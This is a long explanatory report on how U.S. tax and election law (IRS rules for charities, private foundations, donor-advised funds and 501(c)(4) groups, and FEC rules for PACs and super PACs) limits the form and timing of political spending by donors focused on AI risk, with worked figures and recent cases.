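# How U.S. Law Limits the Speed and Form of Political Spending by AI Safety Donors

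## Political money in the United States and the donors concerned with AI risk

Two bodies of federal law regulate political money in the United States. Tax law, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) administers, determines which organisations are exempt from income tax, whether their donors may deduct gifts, and how much political activity an exempt organisation may engage in. Election law, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces, caps gifts to candidates and parties in federal elections and requires people who spend on those elections to disclose their spending. State law governs state races. An organisation can follow one agency's rules and still break the other's. For example, a social welfare group may run advertisements against a senator without losing its tax exemption, but face an FEC penalty if it fails to report them.

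These rules matter to safety donors, a fairly small set of people, companies and foundations that give money mainly to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. Much of what they want depends on government decisions, which can be influenced only for a limited time. Such a political window opens when, for example, a bill reaches a committee vote, the White House drafts an executive order, or a sympathetic legislator faces a primary. Money spent during the window could affect the result, but the same money may have no effect a few months later.

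### What political money buys

The broadest use of political money is persuading the public. A donor pays for research, advertising or events meant to change minds on an issue, without tying the message to a bill or candidate. One such issue is whether AI companies should have to submit new models for outside testing. Lobbying, which is narrower, means trying to influence specific legislation, either by contacting lawmakers directly or by urging the public to contact them. Electoral spending is meant to help elect or defeat candidates.

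An IRS chart compares how far each type of tax-exempt organisation may engage in these activities. Charities may persuade the public freely and lobby within limits, but they must stay out of elections. Social welfare groups may persuade and lobby freely and do a limited amount of electoral work. Political committees exist to influence elections, and the chart marks their issue campaigns and lobbying as limited.

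The edges are less tidy than the labels. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a survey for Congress's own research service, explains that "legislation" in the tax rules includes ballot initiatives and apparently Senate votes on nominees. Contacting an executive agency about anything other than legislation generally falls outside the definition. So a charity that presses White House staff to change a draft executive order on AI is usually not lobbying for tax purposes, while the same charity asking senators to vote for an identical rule is. (A separate statute on the registration of lobbyists draws the line elsewhere.)

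Whether a message counts as issue advocacy or electioneering depends heavily on timing. For tax purposes, the IRS weighs the facts of each case, including whether the message names a candidate, comments on the candidate's positions, mentions voting or appears close to an election. Election law also uses fixed dates. The FEC's summary of *Citizens United* defines an "electioneering communication" as a broadcast, cable or satellite message that refers to an identified federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. An advertisement that discusses AI and names a senator seeking re-election may count as issue advocacy in March. If it runs again in October, the sponsor must report it to the FEC once the sponsor's spending on electioneering communications exceeds $10,000 in the year.

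### Subsidy and corruption

The tax rules limit political activity by charities because Congress has been unwilling to subsidise politics. When a donor deducts a gift to charity, the Treasury in effect bears part of the cost. Congress restricted lobbying by charities in 1934 and barred them from election campaigns in 1954, through a floor amendment by Senator Lyndon Johnson. Chung describes the record of both debates as sparse, so the best statement of the reasoning came later, from the Supreme Court in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). The IRS had refused charity status to a group that planned to lobby substantially, and the group argued that the refusal violated its freedom of speech. The Court answered that Congress had not stopped the group from speaking and had merely declined to subsidise its lobbying. The group could lobby through a social welfare organisation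 and set up a separate charity to take deductible gifts for its other work. Many advocacy organisations still use this structure.

Congress limits political money to prevent corruption, and the Constitution restricts how far those limits can go. In 1974 Congress set $1,000 caps on what a person could give a federal candidate and on what a person could spend independently for or against one. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld the cap on contributions and struck down the cap on independent spending. The FEC's *Buckley v. Valeo* summary gives the reason: a large contribution may be part of a deal with the candidate, but an advertisement not arranged with the candidate is much less useful as a bribe. In January 2010 *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed corporations to spend independently too, but left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v.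 FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the $5,000 cap on contributions to groups that only spend independently. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions that fund it. USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* traces the super PAC, a political committee that takes unlimited contributions for independent spending, to that ruling. All three decisions upheld disclosure requirements.

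Politicians may still feel indebted to people who spend independently on their behalf. According to the FEC's summary, the trial judge in the SpeechNow litigation thought that independence did not rule this out, and pointed to nominally independent groups that spent millions in the 2004 election while keeping close ties to the parties. The appeals court, which by then had to apply *Citizens United*, rejected the objection. For donors, coordination therefore matters more than the amount spent. A person may spend ten million dollars praising a candidate, provided that nobody plans the spending with the campaign.

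Political parties are now exempt from that condition. On June 30, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports the majority's view that only *quid pro quo* corruption, a contribution in exchange for an official act, can justify restrictions on campaign money. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, warned that parties would become a second source of campaign funds, outside the ordinary limits.

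The change is smaller for a safety donor than the headlines suggest. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *NRSC v. FEC*, a note from the law firm Skadden, that the caps on gifts to candidates and parties survive, as do the coordination rules for everybody else. They expect parties to become more attractive to donors, and super PACs and social welfare groups to remain popular because they can accept unlimited sums. That seems right, since a donor with $30,000 to give has a better option than before but one with $3 million is in much the same position.

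### The vehicles

Under federal law, a donor can give to eight main kinds of recipient. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity, named after its section of the tax code, are tax-deductible, and in return the charity accepts the restrictions already described. A private foundation is a charity funded by one or a few donors, and its lobbying is subject to stricter rules. A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a charity, called the sponsor. According to NCFP's *What are donor-advised funds?*, a gift to a DAF is irrevocable and immediately deductible. The IRS says that the sponsor then has legal control of the money, and the donor keeps only the privilege of recommending grants and investments.

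A 501(c)(4) group is a tax-exempt social welfare organisation. An ordinary PAC, or political action committee, accepts limited contributions and may pass limited amounts on to candidates. A super PAC may accept unlimited contributions but, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, may not give to federal candidates in any form, including advertising that it coordinates with them. The remaining groups are candidates' own committees and the parties.

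| Vehicle | Lobbying | Electoral spending | Cap on gifts received | Deductible as charity | Public disclosure of donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | None | No | Yes | Amounts public, names generally withheld |
| Private foundation | In effect none, because of a penalty tax | None | No | Yes | Names and amounts public |
| Donor-advised fund | Only within the sponsoring charity's limits | None | No | Yes, at the time of the gift | As for the sponsoring charity |
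| 501(c)(4) group | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Some, but not as the primary activity | No | No | Names generally withheld; FEC reports may name some donors |
| PAC | Limited | Yes, including limited gifts to candidates | Yes | No | Yes, through the FEC |
| Super PAC | Limited | Unlimited, if independent of candidates and parties | No | No | Yes, though the original source may stay hidden |
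| Candidate | Limited | Yes | Yes; no corporate gifts | No | Yes, through the FEC |
| Party | Limited | Yes, including unlimited coordinated spending | Yes; no corporate gifts to national parties | No | Yes, through the FEC |

No option in the table offers both a tax deduction and any freedom to support candidates. Donors have to choose between the two, usually well before any political opportunity arises, because they get the deduction when they put the money into the charity, foundation or DAF.

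An individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Anyone who wants to spend much more on a single race has to do it independently, usually through a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) group. A super PAC must name its donors, but one of them may be a 501(c)(4) group that keeps its own donors' names private. The original source of the money can therefore remain undisclosed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

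### The donors

The largest grantmaker in the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It also funds work on global health and animal welfare. It began as a vehicle for Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched in 2011, and Moskovitz remains its biggest funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for the regulation of advanced AI and also makes grants.

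All seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving primarily funds. The company itself has given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation. By Transformer's count, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 by the time of the article to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator. No federal candidate could lawfully have accepted the company's gift, which was about fifty times as large.

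For political purposes, these donors differ more in the legal status of their money than in the amount. Once donors have put money into a charity, a private foundation or a donor-advised fund (DAF), they cannot take it back to spend on an election. Shares that an Anthropic employee still owns outright can legally go to any recipient, including 501(c)(4) groups, super PACs and candidates. Several prominent people at Anthropic have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate at least 10% of income to effective charities, but the pledge is not legally binding, so they remain free to use the money for other purposes until they donate it.

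### Permission and time

A donor considering any of these vehicles has to know what the money can legally fund and how soon it can be used. Money that faces fewer legal limits often takes longer to use. A contribution to a candidate is small but can arrive the same afternoon. A donor could legally use shares to fund a super PAC without limit, but shares that can't yet be sold won't help with a vote next month.

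Getting the law changed is the slowest route. The nonprofit Citizens United wanted to show a film about Hillary Clinton before the 2008 primaries, but didn't win the right to do so until January 2010. SpeechNow asked the FEC in November 2007 whether the contribution limits applied to it. The agency had only two of the four commissioners it needed to answer, so SpeechNow sued. It obtained its final judgment in May 2010, after the 2008 presidential election had passed. A safety donor with a few weeks to act has to use the spending vehicles that current law allows.

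## Charitable money and its limits on lobbying and elections

The law bans electoral spending with charitable money, meaning money already in a charity, a private foundation or a DAF, and limits its use for lobbying. The boundaries of both rules are easy to misjudge, and a charity that knows them can do a good deal during a political window.

### The ban on supporting candidates

Charities are "absolutely prohibited" from taking part, directly or indirectly, in a campaign for or against any candidate, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. The ban has no exception for small amounts. It covers federal, state and local office, and it applies to statements as well as money. Under the tax regulations, a "candidate" includes a person whom others have proposed for office, so a charity can break the ban by promoting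 someone who has not yet declared.

A charity that violates the ban on campaign activity can lose its tax exemption. It also owes a tax of 10% of what it spent, and a further 100% if it does not correct the violation. Managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe tax themselves. In flagrant cases, the IRS can demand the tax immediately and ask a court to stop further political spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity*.

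The hard cases involve messages that never ask anyone to vote for a candidate. The main guide to them is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007), which works through 21 hypothetical examples, including two advertisements that name a politician shortly before an election.

In one example, a university buys newspaper advertisements just before a primary in which a senator is running. The ads describe a pending education bill, note that the senator has opposed similar measures, and ask readers to tell him to vote for it. The IRS allows this because the Senate is about to vote on the bill, education has not been an issue between the senator and his opponents, and the ads do not mention the election.

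In the other example, an education charity runs radio advertisements shortly before a governor is up for re-election. The advertisements cite statistics on school funding and urge listeners to tell the governor what they think. They don't mention the governor's position, but the IRS still finds a violation because no vote on school funding is scheduled, the charity has not been running similar advertisements all along, and the governor's opponent has made school funding a campaign issue.

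By this reasoning, an AI safety charity could name a senator in an October advertisement about an AI bill if the Senate were due to vote on the bill that month. The same advertisement would probably break the ban if Congress had already gone home and the challenger was attacking the senator's record on AI. A scheduled vote therefore protects a charity that speaks near an election, but the protection weakens as AI becomes a bigger campaign issue. If outside groups make AI policy the main subject of a race, charities lose some of their freedom to discuss it there.

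A charity can also violate the ban on campaign activity without naming a candidate. In another IRS example, two state senate candidates disagree about a mass transit project. The month before the election, the director of a community development charity gives a speech arguing for mass transit and tells the audience to use their power at the polls. The IRS counts this as a violation, along with a telephone bank that asks voters about environmental policy and offers a ride to the polls only to those who agree with the challenger.

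A charity may publish a voter guide if its content and structure are neutral, and it may link to every candidate's campaign website. A guide limited to one subject is riskier. The IRS's *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations* lists two older rulings on such guides. In 1978 the IRS rejected a conservation group's guide to incumbents' votes on land conservation. The guide was factual and endorsed nobody, but its narrow focus suggested a purpose other than neutral education. In 1980 the IRS accepted a newsletter that reported votes on a charity's chosen issues, because it covered all incumbents, went to the group's ordinary readers, and was not timed or targeted to affect an election. An AI charity is therefore much safer sending a scorecard of votes on AI bills to its regular subscribers at the end of a legislative session than distributing it in contested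 districts in October.

The ban does not cover what a charity's staff do as private citizens. Its director, for example, may personally endorse a candidate or give to a campaign. The director may not do so at the charity's events or in its publications, even if they pay for the space. In one example, a university president endorses a candidate in the alumni newsletter and personally pays for the column, but the IRS still attributes the endorsement to the university.

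Enforcement has been light. The IRS (2008) reported finding violations at more than two-thirds of the organisations it examined under a special compliance programme, but it had warned most of them and proposed revoking exemption only in "a few egregious cases". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026) cites a government audit that counted 205 charities investigated for campaign activity over eight years. But the IRS does sometimes revoke exemptions. In June 2025, eight months after sending its audit report, it stripped a small organisation of charity status over mailings that praised some city council candidates and criticised others (*Determination Letter 202535013*, 2025). A charity could easily influence an election and face the penalty only after the winner had taken office, but it would risk its ability to receive deductible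 gifts for the sake of one race.

### Whether the government's position on churches changes anything

In 2025 the IRS told a federal court that the ban does not cover some of what churches say about elections. Two churches and two religious nonprofits, including National Religious Broadcasters, had sued in August 2024 to overturn the ban. The government at first defended it, citing the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Regan* that Congress may decline to subsidise political activity. After the change of administration, the government joined the plaintiffs on July 7, 2025 in asking the court to approve a settlement. According to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Says Religious Groups Can Discuss Politics During Services*, the proposed text stated that the ban "does not reach speech by a house of worship to its congregation" when the speech addresses elections from a religious perspective and is made through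 the usual channels of a religious service.

The settlement would have bound the IRS only in its dealings with the two churches, and it never took effect. On March 31, 2026, the judge dismissed the case because federal statutes prevent courts from blocking tax enforcement in advance. The judge did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. The plaintiffs appealed, and the Justice Department filed a brief on their side on September 21. The appeals court had not ruled by October 1, as Brumley (2026) reported in *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court*. Even a win for the plaintiffs would not decide whether the ban is constitutional, because the appeal concerns only whether the judge was right to dismiss the case, as da Silva (2026) acknowledges in *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB’s Johnson Amendment Case*, an account published by the lead plaintiff.

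Nothing has changed for secular charities. After the dismissal, the Treasury promised new guidance, but only for houses of worship. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations* distinguished speech inside a religious service from "broader political activity". One objection from Americans United for Separation of Church and State, recorded in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Religious Broadcasters v. Werfel*, was that the settlement would exempt religious charities and leave secular ones under the ban. A secular group might one day claim equal treatment on that ground, but winning would probably take years, and an exception modelled on sermons would be of little use to a group that wanted to buy advertisements. Lawyers' guidance for this year's elections, such as JD Supra's *Charitable Organizations in an Election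 Year*, still warns charities that the IRS will weigh all the facts and circumstances.

### How much a charity may lobby

A charity can choose between two tests that limit its lobbying. By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of its activities. Congress never defined "substantial", and the law firm Morgan Lewis says there is "remarkably little guidance" on what it means. In 1955 a federal appeals court treated less than 5% of a group's time and effort as insubstantial, but in 1972 another rejected a percentage test altogether. The test covers activity as well as spending, so volunteers' work can count.

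Charities complained about this vagueness, and in 1976 Congress gave them an alternative, section 501(h) of the tax code. A charity that chooses it gets a dollar limit on lobbying based on its annual spending. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale: 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of everything above that, up to a maximum limit of $1 million. Only a quarter of the limit may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the general public to contact lawmakers. The rest may go only to direct lobbying, in which the charity itself contacts lawmakers or their staff.

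A charity that spends $10 million a year may spend up to $650,000 on lobbying. The first three steps of the formula allow $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000, and 5% of the remaining $8.5 million adds $425,000. Up to $162,500 of the total may go to grassroots lobbying. The limit reaches its $1 million cap when a charity spends $17 million a year, and it doesn't rise with further spending.

| Annual spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending | Grassroots part |
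|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% | $56,250 |
| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% | $162,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% | $250,000 |

The scale favours small organisations. Ten separate charities that each spend $10 million can spend a combined $6.5 million on lobbying, while one charity that spends $100 million can spend only $1 million. Donors can't get around this by splitting a charity on paper, because affiliated charities with overlapping control share a single limit. A very large charity may be able to lobby more under the older test, since 5% of a $100 million budget is $5 million, but it can't be sure that 5% is within the limit.

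The formula is based on what a charity spends on its work. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* explains that this spending does not include investment management, unrelated businesses and some fundraising costs. A large gift therefore does not raise a charity's lobbying limit until the charity starts to spend the money.

A charity makes the election by filing a one-page form, Form 5768, at any time during the tax year in which it wants the new limit. One that sees an unexpected bill in October can file that month and have the limit apply to the whole year. Churches and private foundations cannot make the election, and few eligible charities do. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025), in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, cite an estimate of about 2% of all charities. Many of the rest probably do no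 lobbying, but a charity that expects to lobby has little apparent reason to keep the vaguer test unless it is very large.

Going over the limit is also less dangerous under section 501(h). The charity pays a 25% tax on the excess, and under the Treasury regulation it loses its exemption only if its lobbying over four years totals more than 150% of its combined limits for those years. In an example from the regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, a charity with combined limits of $355,000 over four years spends $420,000 on lobbying. It exceeds its limit in three of the years and owes $16,250 in tax, but it keeps its exemption because its total is below the $532,500 threshold.

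This leaves room for a burst of spending. Suppose a charity made the election years ago, spends $10 million a year and has never lobbied. Its limits over four years add up to $2.6 million, so it could spend $3.9 million on direct lobbying in a single year without losing its exemption. It would owe about $812,500 in tax and would have to stop lobbying for the next three years. The same rule applies separately to grassroots lobbying, which has a limit one quarter the size of the overall one. Few bills would justify spending this way, but a board could lawfully do it if it believed a once-in-a-decade AI law was at stake.

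Campaigning on a ballot measure also counts as lobbying. The regulations treat advertisements to the public about the measure as direct lobbying, because the voters act as the legislature. A charity can therefore spend its full lobbying limit on a ballot measure, but only a quarter of that limit, the cap on grassroots lobbying, on an advertising campaign about a bill in Congress.

### What falls outside the definition of lobbying

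Much of what a charity would want to do in the first days of a political opportunity does not count toward its lobbying limit. Under the section 501(h) regulations, a message is grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it, and encourages the audience to act, for example by giving a lawmaker's telephone number. A charity can therefore pay for an essay attacking a named AI bill from its ordinary budget if the essay has no call to action.

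The regulations make an exception for paid mass-media advertising close to a vote. The IRS presumes that such an advertisement is grassroots lobbying if it appears in the two weeks before a committee or full chamber votes on a heavily publicized bill, takes a view on the bill's general subject, and either mentions the bill or urges the public to contact lawmakers about that subject. The charity can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements regardless of the legislative calendar, which a first-time advertiser cannot do.

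Several other kinds of work fall outside the limit:

- **Nonpartisan analysis.** A charity may publish research that reaches a firm conclusion about a bill, provided that it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves. It must make the work available to people on both sides and may not directly urge readers to contact lawmakers. If the charity reuses the research in a grassroots campaign within six months, some of the research costs may count as lobbying after all.
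- **Testimony requested in writing.** A charity may advise a legislative committee, and recommend how to vote, if the committee itself asks in writing. A request from one member does not qualify, and the answer must be available to the whole committee.
- **Comments to executive agencies.** Comments on a proposed regulation stay outside the limit, as does pressing officials over how they enforce an existing law. The exception is contact whose main purpose is to influence legislation, as when a charity asks a governor to veto an AI bill.

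The charity can start on the first and third immediately. The second requires a written request, which a friendly committee chair can usually arrange in a day or two, and a charity whose experts already know the committee's staff is much more likely to receive one. A charity may also discuss broad social problems, including the dangers of advanced AI, with legislators, as long as it doesn't address the merits of specific legislation.

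These definitions come from the section 501(h) regulations. Charities that have not made the 501(h) election must rely on older, less detailed rulings, which is another reason to file the form.

### Private foundations

A private foundation faces a penalty from the first dollar of lobbying. Section 4945 of the tax code imposes a 20% tax on each "taxable expenditure", which includes lobbying and electoral spending. A foundation manager who knowingly agreed to the expenditure owes 5% of it, up to $10,000. If the foundation does not correct the expenditure, it owes a further 100%, and a manager who refuses to help correct it owes 50%, up to $20,000. A foundation that spent $100,000 on lobbying and did not correct it would owe $120,000 in tax on top of the $100,000.

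Yet foundations can fund charities that lobby, and how they do so greatly affects the speed of spending. A foundation may make a general support grant, which the charity can use for anything within its purposes, as long as the two have no written or oral agreement to use the grant for lobbying. If the charity then decides to lobby with the money, the lobbying counts against the charity's limit, and the foundation owes no tax on the grant.

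When a foundation funds a specific project, it may give up to the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI legislation and budgets $100,000 of it for lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000. The foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures.

For safety donors, general support is much more useful in an emergency than project grants, because a charity that already holds unrestricted money can start lobbying the day a bill appears. A charity with only project grants must first find another donor, and a foundation that makes a new grant "for the fight over this bill" may create the earmark that triggers the tax.

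A foundation may itself carry out most activities that do not count as lobbying, including nonpartisan analysis and testimony that a committee has requested in writing. It may also give to a 501(c)(4) group for charitable work such as research. Since the recipient is not a charity, the foundation must exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means investigating the recipient beforehand, signing a written agreement with it on how the money will be used, collecting reports on the spending and reporting the grant to the IRS. This takes staff time, and the agreement must rule out lobbying and electoral work, the activities that make a 501(c)(4) group useful to donors.

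### Donor-advised funds

A donor with a DAF can recommend a grant to a charity that lobbies. Under section 4966 of the tax code, the fund's sponsor owes a 20% tax on any distribution to an individual or for a purpose that is not charitable. The sponsor also owes the tax on most distributions to organisations other than public charities, unless it exercises expenditure responsibility. A manager who knowingly approves a taxable distribution owes 5% of it, up to $10,000.

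A DAF can make a grant to a 501(c)(4) group, but the grant must be for a charitable purpose, and the sponsor must carry out the same inquiry, agreement and reporting as a foundation. The regulations that define these duties, known as expenditure responsibility, were written for foundations, and the agreement they require bars lobbying. A sponsor that follows them exactly can fund a 501(c)(4) group's study of AI accidents but not its lobbying. Sponsors can also refuse such grants, and a donor who has not asked in advance may learn of the refusal only after a political opportunity has arisen.

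The quicker route is an unrestricted grant to a charity that has made the section 501(h) election and has room left under its lobbying limit. If the donor earmarks the grant for lobbying, the sponsor may have to count the grant against the sponsor's own limit. Money in these accounts cannot go to a candidate or a super PAC, unless the donor arranges a swap with another donor whose money is still uncommitted. It therefore matters how much of safety donors' wealth is already in the accounts.

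Money from donor-advised funds (DAFs) reaches politically active charities fairly often. Flannery and Mittendorf compared it with other giving, using tax returns that charities filed electronically from 2020 to 2022. They counted a charity as politically engaged if it spent more than 1% of its budget on lobbying, had an affiliate that took part in campaigns, or reported campaign activity of its own. Such charities filed 1.2% of the roughly 721,000 yearly returns in the sample, but received 5.9% of the traceable grants from DAF sponsors and 3.6% of the contributions from other sources. Flannery and Mittendorf calculated that DAF sponsors favoured these charities at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other givers.

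The 5.9% is the share of grants going to organisations with some political involvement. A charity that spends 2% of its budget on lobbying counts as politically engaged, and the figure includes every dollar it receives, even those that pay for research or rent. The share that paid for politics must therefore be much smaller. The study also did not measure how quickly the grants moved.

Flannery and Mittendorf suspect that some donors use DAFs for privacy. A private foundation must publicly name its grantees, while a DAF sponsor lists its grants without showing which donor recommended them. The researchers found that sponsors that received a larger share of their money from private foundations gave a larger share to politically engaged charities. This fits the privacy explanation, but they could not trace individual foundation grants through the sponsors, and foundations that use DAFs may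 be more interested in policy. The more practical finding for a safety donor is that sponsors almost always follow their donors' recommendations, even though the law lets them refuse.

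## Social welfare groups: unlimited lobbying, restricted electoral work

When donors want to push a bill harder than a charity is allowed to, they usually give to a 501(c)(4) group, which has more freedom, but they give up the tax deduction.

### Starting a group

According to the IRS, a 501(c)(4) group may make lobbying its main activity if the legislation relates to the group's purpose. Chung cites older rulings that allow a group to do nothing but lobby. A group set up to reduce AI risk could therefore spend its whole budget on one AI bill, paying for lobbyists and for television ads that give a senator's phone number. A charity would reach its lobbying limit long before it had spent its whole budget this way.

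Founders can have a group running within days. They incorporate a nonprofit under state law, get a taxpayer number and open a bank account. They have 60 days from formation to file Form 8976, a short online notice that costs $50. A group that misses the deadline owes $20 a day, up to $5,000, according to the IRS's *Requirement for Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. The IRS acknowledges the notice within another 60 days, but the group can start work without waiting for the reply. As the National Law Review explains, the form only notifies the IRS that the group exists, and the acknowledgement is not a ruling that the group qualifies for exemption.

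A group that wants the IRS to recognize its 501(c)(4) status can apply on Form 1024-A. Without that recognition, the founders rely on their own reading of the law, and the IRS may later disagree. A charity that loses its status for campaigning or heavy lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4) group.

The paperwork is a small obstacle for a donor facing a vote in six weeks. Finding lobbyists whom the committee's staff already trust probably takes longer, which is a reason to give to an existing group.

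### The primary-activity rule

The tax code requires a 501(c)(4) group to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, and working to elect candidates doesn't count as social welfare. Treasury regulations interpret "exclusively" as "primarily", which allows some electoral work, but they set no numerical limit.

Practitioners usually read the law as barring political activity that reaches 50% or more of a group's total spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* (April 2026). Some support for this reading comes from training materials that the IRS released in January 2014 after a freedom of information request. The materials suggested that social welfare had to make up 51% of a group's activity, according to Bond Case Briefs' *EO Training Materials Suggest 51 Percent Threshold for Social Welfare Activity* (2014).

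Training materials are not law, though, and officially the IRS weighs all the circumstances. Chung lists these as including staff and volunteer time, buildings and equipment, as well as money. A group that spent 45% of its budget on campaign advertisements could fail the test if its volunteers spent nearly all their time knocking on doors for the same candidates.

The IRS also decides for itself which spending is electoral. In *Determination Letter 202022009* (2020), it refused exemption to a group that said political activity made up less than a third of its expenditures. The IRS found that the share was about 60% of direct spending. Many of the group's messages had named candidates close to an election when no legislative vote was expected, a pattern that also counts against charities.

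Public First Action, the AI safety group that Anthropic has funded, ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call and urge him to stand strong for AI safeguards. The IRS can find campaign activity without any request for a vote, and praise for a named politician counts toward that finding. This makes less persuasive Transformer's suggestion that such an advertisement may fall outside the IRS definition because it doesn't directly tell viewers how to vote. If the IRS moved $1 million of advertising from education to electoral work, the group would be hurt both by a $1 million rise in its electoral total and by an equal fall in its other spending.

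Clearer rules are unlikely soon. The IRS proposed some in 2013 but never finalised them after receiving a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred the agency from spending money on new ones. The courts may be getting stricter. In 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that a 501(c)(4) group may not have any "substantial" purpose other than social welfare. The case concerned a healthcare organisation, and Chung notes that courts have often treated the two tests as interchangeable. Still, it would be hard to argue that 49% of a budget is insubstantial, so a group in those states that plans to spend close to half of its budget on elections is taking a larger risk than one that stops at a third.

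### How a restricted gift raises the ceiling

Suppose a group spends $40 million in unrestricted funds in one year. On the usual reading, it can spend just under $20 million on elections and must spend the rest on lobbying, research or public education. Contributions to a super PAC count as electoral spending, so the group can't avoid the limit by giving money to one.

Now a second donor gives another $40 million on the condition that the group use it only for public education. The group's total spending rises to $80 million, half of which is $40 million. Because the restricted gift covers the educational half, the group can spend nearly all of the original $40 million on elections, roughly double what it could spend before.

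The ceiling is the smaller of two amounts: the unrestricted money, or half of the total.

| Unrestricted money | Restricted to education | Half of the total | Most that can go to elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | None | $20 million | Just under $20 million |
| $40 million | $20 million | $30 million | Just under $30 million |
| $40 million | $40 million | $40 million | Just under $40 million |
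| $40 million | $80 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| $10 million | $40 million | $25 million | $10 million |

Each restricted dollar raises the ceiling by fifty cents, which frees fifty cents of unrestricted money for electoral work. Once the restricted money equals the unrestricted money, the group has no more unrestricted money to free. The bottom row shows a group with plenty of restricted money but too few unrestricted donors to reach its ceiling. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action now total $40 million, and Anthropic (2026) says they cannot be used to influence any candidate's election, so they raise that group's ceiling in this way.

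These figures hold only if the group actually spends the restricted money, because the IRS looks at what a group does, and an unspent $40 million doesn't count as public education. A group that spends $38 million on races in September and October must also spend more than $38 million on genuine educational work or lobbying, normally in the same tax year. A programme that large takes time to design and run. A rushed one is likely to consist of advertisements about AI that mention politicians, which the IRS might count as electoral spending. A more cautious group might plan to limit electoral work to 40% of its spending instead of 50%, which would lower the ceilings in the first and third rows to $16 million and $32 million.

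Public First Action seems to have stayed well below the limit on electoral spending. By the eve of the November election, its three super PACs had reported receiving $1 million, $15.4 million and $7.9 million from it, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). It gave another $2 million to an outside super PAC, for a total of $26.3 million. That is about a third of the $80 million that the group said it had raised by June, as reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). However, the legal limit is based on what the group spent rather than what it raised, and its tax return for 2026 is not yet due.

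### The FEC's major-purpose test

A group that satisfies the IRS can still break FEC rules, because the FEC uses its own test to decide who must register as a political committee. Under the FEC's *Supplemental E&J on political committee status* (2007), a group must register if its "major purpose" is the nomination or election of federal candidates and it receives more than $1,000 in contributions or makes more than $1,000 in expenditures in a calendar year. Messages that a group produces independently count as expenditures only if they expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat.

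The two agencies can therefore classify the same advertisement differently. The IRS might count the one about Gottheimer as campaign activity while the FEC does not count it as an expenditure. The IRS also counts work on state races as electoral, whereas the FEC's test concerns federal candidates. A group that spends heavily on the races of state legislators who write AI bills uses up the electoral work that tax law allows it, but comes no closer to having to register with the FEC.

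Almost any active group passes the $1,000 threshold, so whether it counts as a political committee depends on its major purpose, which the FEC judges case by case. The period over which to judge it is unsettled. FEC commissioners who voted against pursuing the nonprofit Americans for Job Security looked at its public statements, founding documents and "overall spending history". In litigation over another group, Crossroads, Public Citizen argued that the FEC should measure major purpose by calendar year, because the statute defines a political committee by its activity "during a calendar year".

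The choice of period matters a lot for a group that saves up for a political opportunity. Such a group might spend $5 million a year on research and lobbying for four years, then $17 million in the fifth, including $12 million on Senate races. Elections would account for 32% of its spending over the five years but 71% in the last one. The group would look like an issue group under the commissioners' approach and like a political committee under Public Citizen's. The IRS, which receives a return every year, might object to the fifth year under either approach.

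Registering as a political committee would subject the group to contribution limits, restrictions on who may give, and disclosure requirements, as the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* explains. Since the *SpeechNow* decision, a group that makes only independent expenditures could avoid the contribution limits by registering as a super PAC, though the main drawback would be that its donors lose their anonymity.

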